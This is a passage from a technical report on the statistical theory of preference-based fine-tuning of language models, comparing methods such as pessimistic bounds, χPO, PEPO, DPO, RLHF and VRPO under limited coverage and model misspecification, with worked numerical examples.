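With a KL penalty, pessimism also allows the fast rate under weaker coverage. Let ζ(y) be the amount by which the lower bound falls short of the true reward. According to *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, the gap in regularized value for a single decision is at most E_{π*}[ζ²]/β, where the average is again over the optimal policy's responses only. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, for the usual KL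 penalty, the known fast-rate guarantees without pessimism need coverage of all policies or contain a factor exponential in 1/β.

That difference can appear in the policies' actual performance, not just in existing proofs. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* gives a single-decision problem with numerical scores in which many responses each appear rarely in the reference data. When β is small compared with the reward range divided by log n (log n is about 12 for n = 170,000), the policy based on plain estimates can lose a constant fraction of the range, even though the data cover π* well, while the pessimistic policy does not.

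### A penalty that matches the coverage coefficient

The confidence bound above requires known features, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to implement directly for a neural network. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, like the KL penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, can serve the same purpose. Huang and colleagues agree with the idea but argue that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty, and propose the χ²-divergence instead.

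Suppose π̂ maximizes E_π[r̂] − β·C_π. Comparing it with any other policy π, and applying the change-of-distribution bound to both, limits the gap in plain reward:

E_π[r*] − E_{π̂}[r*] ≤ √C_π·ε + β·C_π + (√C_{π̂}·ε − β·C_{π̂}).

The bracket contains everything that depends on the learned policy. It has the form uε − βu², with u = √C_{π̂}, and its maximum over u is ε²/(4β). The penalty therefore limits the bracket to this value however far π̂ moves. Setting β = ε/(2√C_π) gives a total bound of 2√C_π·ε, which depends on the coverage of the comparison policy π but not on that of π̂.

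Their algorithm, χPO, obtains this effect by changing one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and clips the resulting reward differences. The first term comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm comes from an added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the reward can still be expressed through the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this combined penalty raises no response's probability by a factor of more than about 11, compared with 22,000 for KL alone.

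Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds the plain gap by a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(C_π·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ, if β is tuned to the comparison policy. Here R is the largest reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V limits the reward differences that these policies imply. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, responses drawn from the reference policy, and a class that contains the best policy for the combined penalty. Choosing β well requires knowing C_π. Without that knowledge, the bound contains C_π instead of its square root.

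An example from their paper compares the two penalties. The data contain n comparisons. Response A has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). One of them has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as does every remaining response. The model class contains only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare response has the reward of 1.

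About 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions fit these data equally well, so maximum likelihood may select the wrong one. No method could find the best response from such data, but A has a coverage coefficient of 2, so a good method should do about as well as A. The table gives the outcome for n = 1,000 when maximum likelihood selects the wrong reward function. The figures are calculated here from the formulas for the two optimal policies.

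| β | Chance of the bad response, KL | Loss compared with A, KL | Chance of the bad response, χ² and KL | Loss compared with A, χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

Under the KL penalty, no β brings the loss much below 0.03, because a small β shifts probability to the bad response and a large β leaves too much on worthless ones. With the combined penalty, β can be small without shifting probability to the bad response. At β = 0.2, however, the combined penalty is stricter than the KL penalty and gives a higher loss. At β = 0.05, the KL policy also reduces the probability of A from 50% to 4%, although annotators prefer A to the other responses in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this drop with reports that DPO can make both preferred and rejected responses less likely.

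### When nobody knows where the responses came from

χPO needs the data to come from the reference policy, and many datasets do not meet this condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose response probabilities are not public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method, PEPO, that does not use those probabilities.

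PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and fits a DPO-like policy to each. The loss contains a shift that makes the estimated reward differences more conservative when a pair has few labels. If 7 of 10 annotators prefer one response, the shift is 0.51, and if 70 of 100 do, it is 0.06. After putting the L policies on a common scale, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value it receives from any of them. A response therefore gains little from high values under only some of the policies. To generate a response, PEPO samples one from a single policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other policies agree, so disagreement slows generation.

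For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that the gap in regularized value is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

min{√(C*·K/n), C*_∞·K/(βn)}.

C* is the coverage coefficient of π* with the unknown data distribution in the denominator. C*_∞ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under π* and its probability under the data distribution. K is e^R times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, holds for every β, and does not require knowing C*.

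The guarantee treats each response as a separate item, so it gives only a weak bound for text. With one prompt, 100 responses, R = 1 and C* = 2, reducing the first expression to 0.1 takes about 5.4 million comparisons. The theory also requires 43 members at 95% confidence in this case, while the language-model experiments used only a few. More members make the pessimism more reliable but leave each member with less data. Barla and colleagues consider the main open problem to be proving a similar guarantee for general policy classes without knowing the data distribution.

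### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Pessimism uses only the existing labels, but new labels can correct the errors in the learned reward. If a policy starts to produce an overrated response, and annotators compare samples from that policy, the response soon appears in the data and its estimated reward falls. The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues uses this effect by collecting its second batch of comparisons from an intermediate policy.

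Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that improving the policy also improves the data. For a policy π with a gap G in regularized value, the coefficient E_{π*}[π*/π], which measures how well π covers the optimal policy, is at most

1 + κ·G/β,

where κ is approximately e^(2R/β). The KL penalty is essential to this result. Without it, a policy that always gives the second-best response can have a tiny gap and never produce the best one. They also prove that offline training on the data from an online learner whose average gap goes to zero eventually reaches a 1/√T rate after T rounds, with no factor for the number of possible responses.

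The lemma's guarantee weakens as κ grows. With R = 1, β = 0.5 and a gap of 0.01, the coefficient is at most 2.2. Lowering β to 0.1 with the same gap raises the bound to about 49 million. The true coverage may be far better, but the lemma does not prove that it is.

Sampling from the current policy also gives annotators little chance to correct the reward model when it underrates a good response, because the policy then rarely produces that response. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing labels cover least. In their four-response problem, this would add labels for the neglected pair. With 11 labels for that pair instead of one, the chance that the majority prefers the wrong response falls from 27% to about 5%, which no number of extra comparisons between responses 1 and 2 could achieve.

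Collecting new comparisons takes time and money, and some developers cannot do it at all. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for improving offline methods.

### The price of wide confidence bounds

Pessimism makes a policy reject good responses along with bad ones when their reward estimates are too uncertain. Suppose a familiar response has a known reward of 0.5, and a rarely labelled one has a true reward of 1, which is also its estimate. If the policy picks the response with the highest lower bound, and the bound is two standard deviations below the estimate, it switches to the better response once the standard deviation is below 0.25. If the margin is ten times wider than necessary, the standard deviation has to fall below 0.025, which takes 100 times as many labels. Until it switches, the policy earns 0.5 less reward than it could.

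The radius f comes from the finite-sample bound of Zhu and colleagues, which uses a pessimistic γ and leaves a constant unspecified. At LB = 3, the γ in their proof makes the radius about 100 times as wide as near-ties would justify. (The proof evaluates γ at 2LB, not at LB as in the lemma.) Theoretical bounds are often this loose. A developer would therefore have to choose the width by experiment.

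Under a KL penalty, the conversion formula gives the loss from unnecessary caution. If r̂ is exact and training subtracts a penalty b(y) from each reward, that penalty becomes the reward error, and the loss is about Var_{π*}(b)/(2β). For example, if b is 0.1 on half of the optimal policy's output and 0.3 on the other half, the loss at β = 0.5 is 0.01. Tripling every penalty raises the loss to about 0.08.

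Pessimism also has no advantage when rules are judged by their worst case over all possible problems. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* cites a 2021 result that greedy, pessimistic and even optimistic rules all achieve the best possible worst-case rate when choosing among a fixed set of options without a KL penalty. Pessimism does better on the narrower set of problems in which the data cover the optimal policy well and some of its competitors badly.

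## When the model cannot represent human preferences

Collecting more labels on neglected responses helps only if the reward model can represent the preferences in those labels. If no parameter values reproduce the true preferences, the learned reward converges to a wrong one, no matter how many comparisons annotators provide. How far the fine-tuned policy then falls short of the best policy depends on which pairs annotators compare, and it can end up worse than the model was before fine-tuning.

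### Three kinds of misspecification

The reward class, the set of reward functions the reward model can express, may be too small to represent human preferences. For instance, a reward that is linear in length cannot express a preference for medium-length answers. Even then, the Bradley–Terry model may describe every annotator's choices perfectly.

Annotators may also choose in a way that does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose they follow it four times out of five and otherwise pick at random. Their labels then make a true reward difference of 2 look like 1.42, and a true difference of 4 look like 2.05. If A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2, the labels for A and C imply a difference of 2.05, but the labels for the other two pairs imply 1.42 + 1.42, or about 2.83. True rewards exist, but no set of rewards fits all three pairs under the Bradley–Terry formula, because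 its logistic function does not match how these annotators choose.

Sometimes no true reward exists. Ye and colleagues cite studies going back to the 1950s in which people's preferences were intransitive. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A reward fitted only to the labels for A–B and B–C predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the actual figure is 30%. The regularized value is undefined for such preferences because its definition includes a true reward. Some methods that Ye and colleagues review instead search for the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimized to produce the preferred response. In this cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

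A policy class that is too small to contain the optimal policy π* affects DPO and RLHF differently. DPO estimates the reward through the policy, so restricting the policy also restricts the rewards that DPO can learn. RLHF can learn the correct reward first and then search for the best policy in the class.

### The limiting parameter

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood converges to the limiting parameter θ̄, which minimizes the expected loss. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, in this limit, DPO minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence is between the true probability that one response beats the other and the probability the model predicts, and its weight is the number of labels for that pair. The same holds for a separate reward model, because it minimizes the same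 loss.

If some parameter value reproduces every true preference, all the divergences are zero at that value, and the number of labels for each pair does not matter. Otherwise the model must fit some pairs badly, and it fits the frequently labelled ones best.

A small example, worked out for this report, shows how much this can matter. A prompt has three responses, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The model can only express rewards of the form r = θ·(response number), so it has to rate response 1 halfway between the other two. The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, β = 0.5, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

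If the comparisons cover only responses 0 and 1, the model matches the true difference of 1 with θ̄ = 1. Because its reward is linear, it then gives response 2 a reward of 2. If the comparisons cover only responses 1 and 2, the true difference is −0.5, so θ̄ = −0.5 and response 0 gets the highest reward.

| Policy | θ | Chance of response 0 | Chance of response 1 | Chance of response 2 | Gap in regularized value |
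|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy π* | none | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0 |
| Best policy the model can express | 0.17 | 23% | 32% | 45% | 0.13 |
| All three pairs labelled equally often | 0.24 | 19% | 31% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.15 |
| Only 0 and 1 labelled | 1 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 0.43 |
| Only 1 and 2 labelled | −0.5 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning on either pair alone produces a policy about three times as far from the optimum as the reference policy. If annotators divide their labels between the two pairs, fine-tuning improves on the reference policy only when about 35% to 59% of the labels compare responses 0 and 1.

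More labels of the same kind make the estimate of θ more precise, but it converges to 1 rather than to 0.17, the value that gives the best policy. With 100 labels for responses 0 and 1, a 95% confidence interval for θ is roughly 0.56 to 1.44. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.96 to 1.04.

### The sandwich covariance

Under misspecification, the sampling variance of θ̂ is its scatter around θ̄. Let B be the covariance matrix of (ℓ − σ(θ̄ᵀz))·z, the prediction error times the feature difference for one comparison, and let A = E[σ′(θ̄ᵀz)·zzᵀ]. The derivation used for a correct model then gives

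Cov(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. When the model is correct, A and B both equal the Fisher information I, and the formula reduces to I⁻¹/n.

Misspecification adds a source of noise to B. Write p* for the true chance that y₁ beats y₂ and p̄ for the model's prediction. For a given pair, the average squared prediction error is

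p*(1 − p*) + (p* − p̄)².

The term p*(1 − p*) measures the randomness of the label. The term (p* − p̄)² is the model's misfit on that pair, and it adds to the sampling variance because each new dataset contains a different mix of pairs. A correct model has no misfit, so getting more of one kind of pair by chance does not shift its estimate in any particular direction.

In the three-response example, suppose each comparison is equally likely to be between responses 0 and 1 or between responses 1 and 2. The higher-numbered response truly wins 73% of the comparisons between 0 and 1 and 38% of those between 1 and 2, but the model predicts 55% for both. This misfit contributes about 13% of B. That contribution would disappear if developers fixed the number of labels for each pair in advance, as Gopalan and colleagues assume.

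A and B are equal in this example, so the usual formula I⁻¹/n would give a correct standard error around the wrong parameter. A small standard error therefore doesn't show that the model is adequate.

### The floor and the effect of sampling error

Let G(θ) be the gap in regularized value of the policy π_θ, the optimal policy for the reward r_θ. Expanding it around θ̄ gives

G(θ̂) ≈ G(θ̄) + gᵀ(θ̂ − θ̄) + ½(θ̂ − θ̄)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ̄),

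where g is the gradient of G at θ̄ and H is its matrix of second derivatives.

G(θ̄) is the floor, the gap that remains with unlimited data of the same kind, and it has two parts. When annotators compare only responses 0 and 1, the floor is 0.433. The first part, 0.127, is the gap of the best policy the model can express, and only a richer model can remove it. The second part, 0.306, arises because θ̄ is not that policy's parameter, and choosing better pairs to compare can remove it.

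The first-order term, gᵀ(θ̂ − θ̄), vanishes for a correct model, because θ̄ then gives the optimal policy and the value is flat there. Under misspecification, g is generally not zero, so the gap changes in proportion to the estimation error and varies between datasets by an amount of order 1/√n. Some datasets give a policy better than the floor, because their error happens to move θ̂ towards the best parameter value.

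These fluctuations largely cancel in the average over datasets. If b is the bias of θ̂ around θ̄, the average is

E[G(θ̂)] ≈ G(θ̄) + gᵀb + tr(H·A⁻¹BA⁻¹)/(2n).

The bias b is of order 1/n, so bias and sampling variance both affect the average at order 1/n. When the model is correct, g is zero and the bias affects the average only through its square, which is of order 1/n², so only the variance matters at order 1/n.

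The table applies the expansion to the three-response example with 1,000 labels.

| Labelled pairs | Floor | Standard deviation of the gap, first-order term | Change in the average gap due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.028 | −0.0005 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.055 | +0.0002 |
| All three equally often | 0.13 | 0.006 | +0.002 |

Sampling error reduces the average gap when annotators compare only responses 0 and 1. The curvature H is negative there, so errors that bring θ̂ closer to the best value reduce the gap more than equal errors in the other direction increase it. For a correct model, H is Σ_{π*}/β, which is never negative, so sampling variance cannot improve the average to this order. Under misspecification, a less variable estimator may therefore leave the average gap unchanged or raise it. In all three rows, the change from sampling error is tiny compared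 with the floor.

### Why fitting the labels does not maximize the value

The gradient g has a simple form when the reward is linear, r_θ = θᵀφ. If Z_θ is the normalizing sum of π_θ, the regularized value is

J(π_θ) = E_{π_θ}[r* − r_θ] + β log Z_θ.

A change in θ affects the expectation in two ways. It shifts the policy's probabilities, which contributes Cov_{π_θ}(φ, r* − r_θ)/β, and it changes r_θ itself, which contributes −E_{π_θ}[φ]. The derivative of β log Z_θ is +E_{π_θ}[φ], so these two averages cancel. At θ̄ this leaves

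∇J = −(1/β)·Cov_{π_θ̄}(φ, r_θ̄ − r*),

and g is the same expression without the minus sign. The value is at a maximum only if the reward error is uncorrelated with every feature over the policy's own responses.

Maximum likelihood imposes a different condition. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, set the two gradients side by side. Written for pairs of responses, the gradient of the value is

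(1/2β)·E[(φ(y) − φ(y′))·((r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r_θ(y) − r_θ(y′)))], with y and y′ drawn from π_θ.

The likelihood's gradient is zero when

E[(φ(y) − φ(y′))·(σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)) − σ(r_θ̄(y) − r_θ̄(y′)))] = 0, with y and y′ drawn from the labelled pairs.

The likelihood used to fit the reward model depends on an average of errors in preference probabilities, while the policy's value depends on an average of errors in rewards, taken over pairs from a different distribution. Neither difference matters for a correct model, because every error in both averages is zero. A misspecified model's errors cancel under the weighting used to fit it, but usually not under the policy's weighting.

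When the labels cover only responses 0 and 1, the model reproduces that pair exactly, so the likelihood condition holds. But the policy gives response 2 with probability 0.87, and the model overrates that response by 1.5. The slope of the value at θ̄ = 1 is −0.39, so reducing θ slightly would improve the policy but worsen the fit to the labels.

Drawing the pairs from the current policy removes most of the mismatch. If annotators in the example always compare responses from the latest policy, θ settles at about 0.16, close to the best value of 0.17, and the gap rounds to 0.127. These values are calculated from the likelihood condition, assuming unlimited labels. The remaining mismatch comes from the logistic function.

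Shi and colleagues study online DPO, which trains on pairs sampled during training. They use the sampling rule from *PILAF* to offset the logistic function's slope as well, and prove that online DPO's gradient then matches the gradient of the regularized value up to an error that grows with the square of the misfit in reward differences. The correction is therefore least reliable when the reward is badly misspecified or rewards span a wide range.

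### When the policy class is too small

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO with unlimited, correct labels makes the policy worse. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter θ controls the policy, which gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making response 1 more likely makes response 2 less likely. The reference policy is uniform, and nearly all the labeled comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes response 2, the best response, less likely.

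The proof assumes a large β, but the formula for the policy gives exact figures for any β. At β = 1, if every label compares responses 1 and 3, the chance of the best response falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. Optimizing the same one-parameter policy against the true reward would set θ near −1, raising the chance of the best response to about 66% and the average reward to 2.42.

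In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so no policy can raise any probability by a factor of more than 3. They conclude that good coverage does not guarantee a good policy. However, only the reference policy has good coverage here, since the labels hardly ever include the best response. If annotators compared pairs drawn from the reference policy, DPO would move θ in the right direction, to about −0.43 at β = 1, and raise the average reward to 2.17 (figures calculated for this report). The example therefore shows that unbalanced labels can cause a lasting error when the policy class is restricted.

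The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra reward term. A penalty keeps these terms close to combinations that would not, to first order, change the best policy in the class. The extra terms can represent the part of the true reward that the policy cannot, so that part no longer distorts θ. In the example, an extra term of 1.5 for each of responses 1 and 2, together with θ = −0.5/β, reproduces the true rewards up to a constant, and this θ is in the right direction.

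The theoretical result holds only with a large β and unlimited data. The extra terms also cannot replace missing comparisons. If annotators never label a pair that includes response 2, many combinations of θ and the extra terms fit the data equally well.

### RLHF and DPO with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF, DPO and online DPO when different model classes are too small. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, offline comparisons come from the reference policy, data are unlimited, and every optimization is exact. They measure the gap in regularized value.

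| Reward class contains r* | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not, even with online sampling |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; RLHF may not |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO give the same policy; online DPO can do better |
| No | No, and one class can express more rewards | Either RLHF or DPO can be better |

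One example illustrates both rows in which only one class is too small. Two responses have a reward of 1, and a third, whose features lie halfway between theirs, has a reward of 0. A reward or log-probability that is linear in these features cannot rank both good responses above the bad one.

Suppose the policy has this restriction and RLHF knows the true reward. DPO stays at the uniform policy whatever β is, because any move that favours one good response over the bad one makes the other good response worse than the bad one. At β = 0.1, the uniform policy has a regularized value of 0.67. RLHF can give one of the good responses almost every time, for a value of 0.89. If instead the reward has the restriction and the policy does not, the fitted reward is the same for all three responses. RLHF then returns the reference policy, while DPO finds π*, whose value is 0.96. (The values are calculated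 here from the example's formulas.)

The example with responses 0, 1 and 2 also falls under the case in which both classes can express the same rewards. RLHF and DPO would both fit θ̄ = 1 to labels for responses 0 and 1 and lose 0.43.

It is hard to know which row applies to language models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward class is the smaller one. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the response is likely to turn out. The optimal choice depends on both the reward and how the reference policy would continue the text. A model of a given size may therefore be large enough to represent the reward but not the optimal policy.

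An experiment tested the rankings by fine-tuning GPT-2-large, with another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. It restricted the policy class by freezing half of the policy's layers, and the reward class by training only the last layers of the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was restricted and the reward was exact, but worse when the reward model was restricted and the policy was not. Both results match the theory, although they come from a single small model and three random seeds.

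The rankings also depend on exact optimization. In the film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO did worse than DPO even though it had the exact reward. Under Shi and colleagues' theory, this could not happen if PPO had found the best policy.

With a finite dataset, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when neither model class is too small. Shi and colleagues describe a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model trained on n comparisons can exploit this sparsity to keep its mean squared error at most of order √(k log d / n). The rewards implied by DPO's policy also reflect the reference policy's behaviour and are not sparse, so DPO's error is at least of order d/n. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, so the theorem implies an advantage for RLHF only on smaller datasets. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and constants ignored,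 the limit is about 14,500 comparisons.

### Bounds on the remaining error

The RLHF bound of Nika and colleagues contained a constant 2ε_app, where ε_app is the largest error of the best linear reward. For DPO, the added term is the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of

β·KL(π_θ*‖π*),

where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy. If β shrinks like 1/√n and the divergence stays bounded, this term goes to zero. They conclude that DPO can avoid the constant error if developers choose β well.

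Both results assume Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1, a linear reward class, log-linear policies that include the reference policy, and exact optimization. Both are upper bounds that include the loss in unregularized reward caused by the KL penalty. The 2ε_app term refers to the linear reward closest to the true reward, which may not be the one that maximum likelihood finds.

They also assume at the start of this analysis that the optimal policy is log-linear. In that case, π_θ* equals π*, the divergence is zero for every β, and DPO has the same advantage that Shi and colleagues find when only the reward class is too small.

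If the optimal policy is not log-linear, lowering β may not help. By the loss identity, β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) is exactly the regularized gap of π_θ*. As β goes to zero, this gap approaches the plain-reward gap of the best policy in the class. In the example with responses 0, 1 and 2, no log-linear policy has an average reward above 0.58, while the best response has a reward of 1. The added term therefore approaches 0.42, and the divergence grows like 0.42/β instead of staying bounded. (This argument is worked out here and does not appear in their paper.)

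For a learner that chooses its own responses, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a bound that is quadratic in the misspecification. The learner receives noisy numerical scores, as in the online setting of Zhao and colleagues, but its class only has to contain a reward within ζ of the true one on every response. Over T rounds, the total gap in regularized value is at most of order

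(1/β)·(d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²),

with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of rewards in the class and d measures how hard it is to explore. Dividing by T leaves an error of order ζ²/β per round that never disappears. The learner has to know ζ, because it adds ζ to its bonus for uncertain responses. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the method with several candidate values and selecting among them.

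The term ζ²/β is consistent with the earlier bound of R²/(8β). If a learned reward is within ζ of the truth, its errors differ by at most 2ζ, so its policy loses at most ζ²/(2β). In the three-response example, with a constant added to the model, the best line is within 0.375 of the true rewards, which gives a bound of 0.14. The best policy the model can express has a gap of 0.13. Using labels for only responses 0 and 1 gave a gap of 0.43, because the fitted line was not the best one. The small bound therefore applies to a learner that keeps testing the responses it favours, but it is not guaranteed for a fixed set of comparisons.

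Nika and colleagues measure plain reward, so their term 2ε_app is linear in the misspecification, while Hong and colleagues measure regularized value, so their term ζ²/β is quadratic.

In all four analyses, an error caused by a restricted model class persists with more data of the same kind unless the method avoids the restricted model, as DPO does when only the reward class is too small. All four also assume that a true reward exists. Hong and colleagues leave learning from preferences to future work, and the other three assume the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so none of these results bounds the loss when annotators' preferences form a cycle.

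## Reducing the variance of the estimate

Developers who cannot afford more labels can reduce sampling error by using their existing comparisons more efficiently or by choosing more informative ones. Whether a less variable estimate gives a better policy depends on whether the model is correct and on how one measures value.

### A corrected loss

Ye and colleagues propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which changes the loss but not the labelled data. It uses two models of human preferences. The primary model is the usual one, either a reward model or a DPO policy with parameters θ. The auxiliary model predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer one response to another. It is more flexible than the primary model and need not assign rewards, so it can represent preferences that form a cycle. Developers train it first and then keep it fixed.

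Let L(pair, label; θ) be the usual loss, which is −log of the probability that the primary model gives to the observed label. Let M(pair; θ) be the average of L over the two possible labels, weighted by the auxiliary model's probabilities. VRPO minimizes the average over the dataset of

L(labelled pair, label; θ) − M(labelled pair; θ) + E[M(fresh pair; θ)].

A fresh pair is two new responses sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt. It needs no label because M uses only the auxiliary model's prediction.

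Suppose the dataset happens to contain many pairs that pull θ upwards. The auxiliary model's predictions for those pairs also pull θ upwards, compared with its predictions for fresh pairs. Subtracting the contribution of the predictions for the dataset's pairs and adding the contribution of those for fresh pairs cancels much of the accidental pull. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate.

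The correction has mean zero if both labelled responses come from the reference policy. The labelled pair and the fresh pair then have the same distribution for any prompt, so M has the same average on both for every θ, however poor the auxiliary model is. The correction therefore does not change the expected loss, and the VRPO estimate θ̃ converges to the same limiting parameter θ̄ as the usual estimate θ̂.

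If developers have the wrong reference policy, the correction no longer averages to zero. Theorem 6.1 of Ye and colleagues offers some protection, called double robustness. When the primary model is correct, θ̃ still converges to the right value if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is correct. With an exact auxiliary model, L and M cancel on average, which leaves a loss on fresh pairs. Those pairs come from the wrong policy, but a correct model fits the preferences on any set of pairs with the same θ. (Several of the same researchers also wrote *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, which takes its name from this property.)

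A misspecified model has no such protection, because θ̄ then depends on which pairs the loss covers. In the earlier example with responses 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and the gap in regularized value with unlimited data is 0.13. Suppose the auxiliary model is exact, but developers draw the fresh pairs from a policy that gives responses 0 and 1 45% of the time each and response 2 only 10%. The estimate then converges to 0.51 instead of 0.24, and the gap rises to 0.22, which is worse than the 0.15 of the reference policy without any fine-tuning. (These figures are calculated here.)

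### Which part of the variance it removes

VRPO can reduce only part of the variance in the sandwich covariance A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. B measures how much (ℓ − p̄)·z varies between comparisons, where ℓ is the label, p̄ the primary model's prediction and z the feature difference. Some of this variation comes from annotators' random choices and some from the mix of prompts. The rest comes from which pairs of responses were sampled from the reference policy for each prompt, and VRPO reduces only this part.

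For a given pair, the average of (ℓ − p̄)·z over possible labels is (p* − p̄)·z, where p* is the true preference probability. Let B_pair be the covariance of (p* − p̄)·z across pairs for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Theorem 6.2 of Ye and colleagues, numbered 5.2 in an earlier version, states that

Var(θ̂) − Var(θ̃) = A⁻¹B_pair A⁻¹/n + O(d^(3/2)/(λ²n^(3/2))) + O(‖p_η − p*‖²/(λ²n)).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and ‖p_η − p*‖ is the largest error in the auxiliary model's probabilities. The leading term is never negative. The biases of θ̂ and θ̃ are both at most of order d/n.

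If the primary model is correct, p̄ equals p* on every pair, so B_pair is zero and VRPO has no asymptotic advantage over the usual estimate. It also has none if the reference policy always generates the same response, because the two responses in a pair are identical.

An imperfect auxiliary model can even make the estimate more variable. If developers train it on separate data, the variance calculation gives an exact rule: VRPO replaces the covariance of (p* − p̄)·z across pairs with that of (p* − p_η)·z. The estimate therefore improves when the auxiliary model fits the preferences better than the primary model in this sense. When the primary model is correct, any error in the auxiliary model that varies between pairs adds variance. (This rule is worked out here, but it agrees with the last term of the theorem.)

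The possible gain depends on the size of the primary model's misfit relative to the label noise. In the three-response example, the misfit accounts for 4.4% of B, so even a perfect auxiliary model would help only about as much as collecting 5% more labels. The gain would be larger if annotators agreed strongly about pairs that the primary model fits badly. For example, if 95% of annotators prefer one response but the model predicts 60%, the label noise is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the squared misfit is 0.35² = 0.12. The misfit then makes up 72% of the average squared prediction error on that pair.

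If the auxiliary model were perfect, training the primary model on fresh pairs alone would be more precise than VRPO, because ignoring the human labels would remove the label noise too. VRPO keeps the labels because they correct the auxiliary model's mistakes.

This protection weakens if both models learn from the same labels. Ye and colleagues use the same base model and dataset for their preference models so that the auxiliary model brings in no extra information. But if the auxiliary model memorized every training label, L and M would be equal on every labelled pair, so only the loss on fresh pairs would remain and the labels could no longer correct it. Splitting the data and correcting each comparison with an auxiliary model trained on other comparisons would avoid this problem.

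### From lower variance to a smaller gap

Theorem 6.3 of Ye and colleagues, previously 5.3, connects the variance to the policy. Let J(θ) be the plain reward of the policy with parameter θ, and R(θ) its shortfall from the optimal policy. The theorem states that

E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ̄) + tr(Var(θ̂)·(−∇²J(θ̄))) + O(d^(3/2)/(λ³n^(3/2))),

and that the same formula holds for θ̃. Since both methods share the floor R(θ̄) and VRPO has the smaller covariance, Ye and colleagues conclude that it also has the smaller expected gap.

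The statement omits the factor of ½ that appears in any second-order expansion. The proof expands J around θ̄ and obtains ½·tr(Var(θ̂)·(−∇²J(θ̄))). Omitting the ½ doubles the predicted effect of the variance but does not change how the methods rank.

Condition (B2), which the proof uses to remove the first-order term, is a more serious difficulty. It requires θ̄ to give the highest expected reward of any parameter value. Ye and colleagues call this assumption restrictive. Because J is plain reward, the condition generally fails even when the model is correct and β is fixed. In that case, the limiting parameter gives the optimal policy for regularized value, and exaggerating the reward differences would increase plain reward further.

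In the earlier example with two responses, the true difference in reward is 0.5, the reference policy gives each response half of the time, and β = 0.5. At the true parameter, the slope of plain reward is 0.20 instead of zero. With 100 labels, the estimated difference has a variance of 0.043 and a bias of 0.005.

| Calculation | Predicted increase in the plain-reward gap from sampling |
|---|---|
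| Formula as stated in Theorem 6.3 | 0.0077 |
| With the factor of ½ from the proof | 0.0039 |
| With the factor of ½ and the first-order term | 0.0028 |

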